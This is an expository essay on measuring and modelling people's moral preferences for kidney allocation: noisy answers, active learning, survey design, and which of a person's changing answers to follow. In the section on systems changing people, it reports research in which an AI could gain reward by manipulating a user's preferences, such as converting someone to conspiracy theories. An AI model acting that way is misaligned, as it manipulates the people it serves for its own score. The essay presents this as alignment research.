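In noise-robust training, the model allows for the possibility that some answers are mistakes. A common way to do this is to assume that people record the opposite of what they meant with probability $\varepsilon$:

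$$P(\text{answer } A) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

Suppose the model assigns a 99.9% probability to someone preferring A, and they answer B. In an ordinary logistic model, this answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance, and fitting it may change the weights considerably. With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, the answer has about a one-in-ten chance, so it changes the weights much less.

Repeated easy pairs can help set $\varepsilon$, because nearly all departures from the usual answer on such pairs are likely to be slips. People in the small kidney studies departed from their usual answer on the easy pairs at most 1% of the time, which suggests $\varepsilon$ should be low. Inconsistent answers on hard pairs aren't a reason to raise it, since the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for them. If someone really changes their mind late in a study, noise-robust training may treat their new answers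 as mistakes.

### Choosing the next question

Active learning can shorten a survey by choosing each question based on the previous answers. It tends to choose questions where the model gives both options similar probabilities. If the model already gives someone a very high probability of choosing A, then observing that choice adds almost no information. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information in an answer is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing A, as long as the patients' features differ by similar amounts from one question to the next.

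| Gap between the patients' scores | Chance of choosing the higher-scoring patient | Information, $p(1-p)$ | Chance that two answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 91% |

An answer to a tied pair is more than five times as informative as an answer to a pair with a gap of 3. But two answers from the same person to the same pair disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the first option, and this is exactly twice the information in one answer. So if the model is right, the most informative questions are always the least stable. Answers to close pairs are informative because they help locate the balance between two features, though any single answer locates it only roughly.

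A program that treats every answer as accurate can still go wrong, because an accidental answer affects which questions come next. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated respondents. They compared random questions with two kinds of active learning. One asks about the pair closest to the point where the fitted model's prediction would switch from A to B. The other, a Bayesian method, asks the question whose answer should reveal the most about the person's preferences.

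Both methods select questions whose answers the program can't yet predict, but this uncertainty can arise in two ways. Half of the plausible sets of weights might strongly favour A and the other half B, in which case the person's answer will help to rule some of them out. Or every plausible set might give the person an even chance of choosing A or B, in which case the answer won't help to rule any out. The Bayesian method gives priority to the first kind of question.

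This may be why it performed well when the simulated respondents had fixed weights but sometimes made errors on close calls. When those errors were large, it still did better than choosing questions at random, while the simpler method lost its advantage. But when the weights varied randomly from question to question, neither method did much better than random choice in most of the simulations.

Active learning could also do harm if respondents changed their preferences partway through. With five features and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian method again outperformed random questions within about ten more, at least when respondents simplified by keeping only their most important feature. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did the same as or worse than random questions for the rest of the 50-question survey, because they chose questions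 to refine preferences the respondent no longer had. The researchers suggest ignoring some early answers or giving recent ones more weight, but this requires the designer to know that the change is coming.

These results come from simulated people with mostly simple preferences, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Researchers could find out which kind of noise real people have by repeating two kinds of closely matched pairs in a survey: pairs with small differences, and pairs with large differences that cancel out. If people's weights vary, their answers should be less stable when the differences are large. If people only make errors after adding everything up, their answers should be equally stable for both kinds.

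### A workable survey

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of questions, with at least 20 other questions between the original and the repeat, and having each person repeat at least 15 to 20. A short survey can't meet both targets, since even 15 repeats at 8% would require nearly 190 questions. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate for one person. If someone's true rate of giving the same answer twice is 80%, the estimate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. With 20 repeats each from 400 people, however, the group's average can be estimated to within a point or two. Repeats are therefore more useful for learning how noisy different kinds of question are than for grading individuals.

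For kidney choices, two sessions of 60 questions would be enough to do this:

| Session | Pairs shown for the first time | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 5 of the same pairs, at least 20 questions later |
| Second, two weeks later | 40 | 20 pairs from the first session, including those 5 |

The new pairs should be random, to give a fair test of how well a model predicts ordinary cases. The other 15 repeats should include easy, moderate and close pairs, according to a model fitted to each person's first session. For every pair, people could say that one patient has a much stronger claim, that one has a slightly stronger claim, or that they have no preference.

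Researchers would fit a Bradley-Terry model to the individual answers from the first session, not to the majority answers, and test its predicted probabilities on the 40 new pairs in the second session. They could drop sessions with failed attention checks, but should keep people who are merely inconsistent, or at least publish the results with and without them.

The five pairs that appear twice in the first session help distinguish momentary wavering from lasting change. If answers two weeks apart agree about as often as answers in the same session, the model should weight all answers equally. If they agree clearly less often, the researchers could add a third session and check whether giving recent answers more weight helps predict the answers in that session.

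At the pace and pay rate of Keswani and colleagues' study, two sessions would cost about $8.80 per person, including about $1.80 for the 25 repeats.

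## When a person's answers change, which should a model follow?

Suppose someone sees the same pair of patients in five sessions and chooses A, A, A, B and B. A model could follow the first answer, the last one or the most frequent one. It could treat the person as 60% in favour of A. Or the researchers could leave the case open until they ask the person what changed.

The first answer comes before boredom sets in, and before the survey or any system built from it can influence the person. But it is also the least practised answer, and the person may never have thought about kidney allocation before the survey. The last answer draws on whatever the person has learned since, and following it respects their right to change their mind. We normally accept what people say now over what they said before. In a long survey, though, people may also be most tired when they give their last answer.

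If a person's views haven't changed, their most frequent answer is the best guess at what they would say on another day, and one mistaken answer is unlikely to change it. If they have changed their mind, the most frequent answer remains the old one until they have given the new one more often. The person above would have to choose B in two more sessions before B overtook A. A mixture preserves the uncertainty, which helps in deciding when to ask again, but it doesn't settle who gets the kidney. It can also describe a view the person never held, since someone who firmly preferred A and then firmly preferred B was at no point 60% in favour of A.

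Asking the person is the most direct way to tell whether a changed answer is a correction or a slip. But asking takes time, and people sometimes give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. A hospital with a kidney ready to transplant can't wait for an interview, so even a system that asks needs a default rule for which answer to follow.

### Legitimate and arbitrary changes

Keswani and colleagues think a model should follow legitimate changes and ignore arbitrary ones. They call a change legitimate if, for example, the person's judgement has developed through experience and reflection, and arbitrary if it comes from something like fatigue or a lapse of attention.

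This distinction depends on why the answers changed, so the same choices can be classified either way. For example, people with stable answers drifted towards using fewer features. If this came from fatigue, the model should arguably follow their early choices, and if their preferences were still forming, it should follow the late ones. One of them might weigh both dependents and years of life gained at first, but only years gained by the end. Given a parent of three who would gain 10 years and a childless patient who would gain 12, a model of the early choices might choose the parent, while a model of the late choices would choose the childless patient.

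The people with unstable answers used many features throughout, which also has two possible explanations. They may not have formed their preferences yet, in which case Keswani and colleagues would keep showing them cases and wait. Or they may want to think through every case in detail, in which case the researchers would follow the participants' current preferences and point out the inconsistencies to them.

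Pointing out inconsistencies to people seems worthwhile in either case. If someone sees both of their answers to the same pair and says which one they stand by, that gives a judgement the repeated surveys didn't collect. Some people will just pick one to look consistent. But the question takes seconds, and people can answer it without knowing why they wavered.

Someone also has to decide which causes of change are legitimate, and a designer who dislikes people's later views could attribute them to fatigue. Setting the rule before collecting the data would help. For instance, a change might count as legitimate only if it lasts after a few days' rest and the person endorses it after seeing both answers.

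### Answers that nobody has questioned

Dolan, Cookson and Ferguson (1999), in *Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting*, studied what happens to people's views when they have a chance to reflect. They wrote to 1,000 patients of two general practices in York. Of the 207 who agreed to take part, they invited 72, and 60 came. The participants were split into ten groups of five to seven, and each group met twice, two weeks apart, for about two hours each time. Participants filled in a questionnaire near the start of the first meeting and answered three of its questions again at the end of the second. In between, they discussed the questions and made group decisions about imaginary patients. The moderators kept the discussion going but didn't try to supply new information.

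Dolan and colleagues asked whether people with each of 21 characteristics should get more, less or the same priority for health care. At first, about half of the participants wanted to give lower priority to smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs. After the discussions, many no longer did. The results are reported as separate percentages for participants who smoked and those who didn't, which fit a group of 15 smokers and 45 non-smokers. If that was the split, about 22 of the 60 still wanted lower priority for heavy drinkers at the end, and about 19 wanted it for smokers.

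Across the 21 characteristics, 105 answers moved to "the same" priority and 17 moved away from it. If people's views had stayed fixed and their answers had varied only at random, we would expect about as many moves in each direction.

It's less clear that reflection caused the shift. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without discussion, so repeating the questionnaire may itself have had some effect. About four hours of meetings with neighbours, some of them smokers, may also have made people reluctant to penalise smoking, whatever they thought privately.

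Participants became slightly less lenient on a separate question. The number who wanted lower priority for people largely responsible for their own illness rose from 17 at the start to 21 at the end. At the start, far more people would have penalised heavy drinkers than accepted the general principle that might justify it, but by the end the numbers were almost equal. Discussion may have made people's answers more consistent rather than simply more lenient, although the totals don't show whether the same people gave both answers.

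Abelson, Eyles and colleagues used a controlled design in *Does deliberation make a difference?* (2003) to study citizens setting health goals for their community. They concluded that more deliberation may make people's views more open to change but can also entrench them.

An answer can therefore be stable because nobody has yet questioned it. Many of the people in York who wanted to penalise heavy drinkers would presumably have said so again a week later if they had talked to no one. Alcohol is also one of the features in the kidney surveys, where people see up to 600 pairs of patients without hearing any arguments. If someone always chooses the patient who drank less, we can't tell whether they would still do so after discussing it. Rawls wanted considered judgements to meet several conditions besides stability, and this is a practical reason to agree with him.

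If the discussion was fair, there is more reason to treat the answers people gave after it as their considered views than the ones they gave before. But after the discussions, fewer participants wanted the public to have more say in setting priorities, which is awkward for anyone building a model from public opinion.

Researchers can also ask people why their views changed during a discussion. For *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare*, Jansen, Baltussen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 8 of the forum's 24 members before and after three weekends of deliberation, partly to find out why they thought their opinions had changed. Similar interviews with a small sample of survey respondents could show which kinds of change are common.

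### When the system changes the person

People may also change their answers because of the system that is learning from them. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Conitzer and colleagues (2020) gave people random feedback on their decisions about kidney patients and told them it came from an AI. The researchers found some evidence that the feedback influenced later judgements. If a hospital retrained a model on the choices its doctors made after seeing the model's recommendations, the model might partly be learning from its own recommendations. The doctors' answers would probably also look more stable.

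*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general problem. In one example, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. The assistant has to disregard either her earlier request or her later one. The problem gets worse if the assistant can influence what Alice will want.

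Designers usually train such a system to make a total score as high as possible:

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $a_t$ is the system's action at step $t$, $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ are the situations before and after it, and $H$ is the number of steps. $R_\theta$ is the score given by a person in state $\theta$, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. If $\theta$ can change, the designer has to choose which version of the person does the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing, including these five:

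| Who does the scoring | Similar existing practice | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person as they were at the start | Learning someone's preferences once and then acting on them | Locks in views that the person might have outgrown |
| The person as they are at each step | Recommender systems trained on clicks | The system can gain by making the person easier to satisfy |
| The person as they are at the end | Chatbots trained on ratings of finished responses | Earlier objections don't count, so there is even more to gain from influence |
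| The person as they would have been without the system | A few research proposals | The system can't get credit for helping people improve their views |
| Every possible version, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Proposed by Carroll and colleagues | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Their example for the second row is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He scores the first one he is shown −100, but seeing it turns him into an enthusiast who scores each later one +100. A system that planned at least three steps ahead would therefore convert him. Using Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but if he was already an enthusiast when the system learned his preferences, it would try to keep him that way. Retraining the system regularly might not help, because Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

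All eight rules can either encourage unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. The evidence comes from toy examples with invented scores, so it shows that each rule can fail but not how often. A model fitted to 60 kidney choices has no incentive to influence people, since it only predicts choices and doesn't plan ahead. It could still influence them by accident, as the random feedback apparently did. A hospital could guard against this by collecting doctors' choices before showing them any recommendation.

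Preferences might also shift across a whole population. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a theoretical model of AI that commits its users to cooperating. This encourages cooperation from people who are willing to cooperate if others do, but it also gives selfish people a material advantage, so the share of willing cooperators falls over time. In the model, their share need not fall if people can refuse to deal with one another.

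### Who bears the cost

Some people may change their answers because they are indifferent between two patients, but Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice matters to the patients. Wavering between a candy bar and a piece of fruit hardly matters, but the researchers don't think policies for allocating scarce organs should be based on surveys that never check whether answers change.

A model can make things worse for patients by turning a slight preference into a fixed rule. If a person has a 52% chance of choosing A, a model that always picks the more likely option will give the kidney to A every time. Patients like B would go from a nearly even chance to none. In close cases, a lottery or a separate tie-breaker such as waiting time would be fairer to them, but the model would first have to identify which cases are close. This is one reason to model indifference explicitly, as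 Boerstler and colleagues recommend.

Leaving out people who waver also skews whose values the model represents. In Keswani and colleagues' study, people with unstable answers seemed to use more features. Random answers may exaggerate that difference, but if it is partly real, a model based only on the steadier half would underrepresent people who try to consider everything about a patient. Dropping the less consistent chatbot raters had a similar effect, since those who remained judged more harshly.

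### Pooling many people's answers

One reply is that changes in individual answers matter little if enough people respond, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) uses 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, so no one person's bad mood could affect the result. But visitors made an average of 14 choices each, barely more than one session of 13, so the data can't show how stable most people's choices are.

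Boerstler and colleagues object that instability can leave the group's choice uncertain, as with the pair on which answers split 53% to 47%. They are right that the majority is uncertain, but this is mostly because only 52 people took part, and only slightly because people wavered. Judging by how much people's scores varied, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. It would be about 14 if each of them had answered only once, and 0.1 if a million people had answered once each.

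Pooling answers from more people won't help, however, if one side answers less consistently than the other. Suppose 48% of people usually choose A, and do so 95% of the time, while the other 52% usually choose B, but only 75% of the time. Then A gets about 59% of the answers, even though most people usually choose B. Researchers would have to ask the same people more than once to discover this. Pooling also can't correct an influence that pushes nearly everyone the same way, such as never having heard the case for treating drinkers equally.

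Pooling answers can also hide minority views. In the York study, 13% of smokers and 44% of non-smokers wanted heavy drinkers to have lower priority. The combined figure is about 37%, much closer to the non-smokers' figure because there were three times as many of them. Even a large number of other people's answers is a poor substitute for a doctor's own if the tool is meant to help that doctor apply their own values.

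*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) makes a more basic objection to averaging people's moral judgments. When visitors to a contest guessed the weight of an ox, their average was very close to the true weight. An average moral judgment can't be checked against a measurement, and it often just reflects what the majority already thinks. In parts of Europe, for instance, it would include prejudice against Roma people. This is a good argument against treating the average as the right answer, but a weaker one against using it to break ties between patients, where people disagree and someone has to choose, as long as the designers rule out discrimination beforehand.

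### Asking about goals instead of patients

If people waver when choosing between individual patients, it might be better to ask what they want the whole system to achieve. Zilberstein and colleagues did this for heart transplants in 2026. Participants compared two sets of yearly national results and could choose either one or say that it was too close to call. In one example, option B would extend each recipient's life slightly more and prevent 692 deaths on the waiting list, but would mean 95 fewer transplants and a lower transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities.

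The 26 participants, recruited through academic communities, answered about 40 questions each. On average, they gave the most weight to years of life gained (0.37 out of 1) and survival on the waiting list (0.28). In simulations, a policy designed around these weights achieved 95% of the best possible score, compared with 66% for the current policy.

Their paper reports no test of whether people would give the same answers on another day. After the main questions, each participant answered ten new ones. The fitted weights correctly predicted 75.8% of these responses, or 80% when those too close to call were excluded. Because the questions were new, the errors could have come from the model or from inconsistent answers.

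Answers about goals could be more stable than answers about patients, since people may think harder about a choice that affects thousands. They could also be less stable, because a national transplant rate is harder to picture than a parent with two children, and Converse found his clearest signs of random answering on an abstract question about government. The closest retest may be Luyten and Kessels' Flemish survey on vaccination programmes, where most of the group's priorities were stable, though individuals' priorities may not have been.

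Unstable weights might matter less in this kind of system. In the same simulations, a policy that always chose the patient expected to gain the most years of life scored 92%, although it ignored the other five goals. Small changes in the weights would therefore probably not turn a good policy into a bad one. A larger shift, such as from extra years of life towards fairness, could still matter, and the designers would again have to choose between the earlier and later answers. To find out how often this happens, they could ask the same 26 people ten of the questions again two weeks later. This would estimate how often the two sets of answers agree, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.
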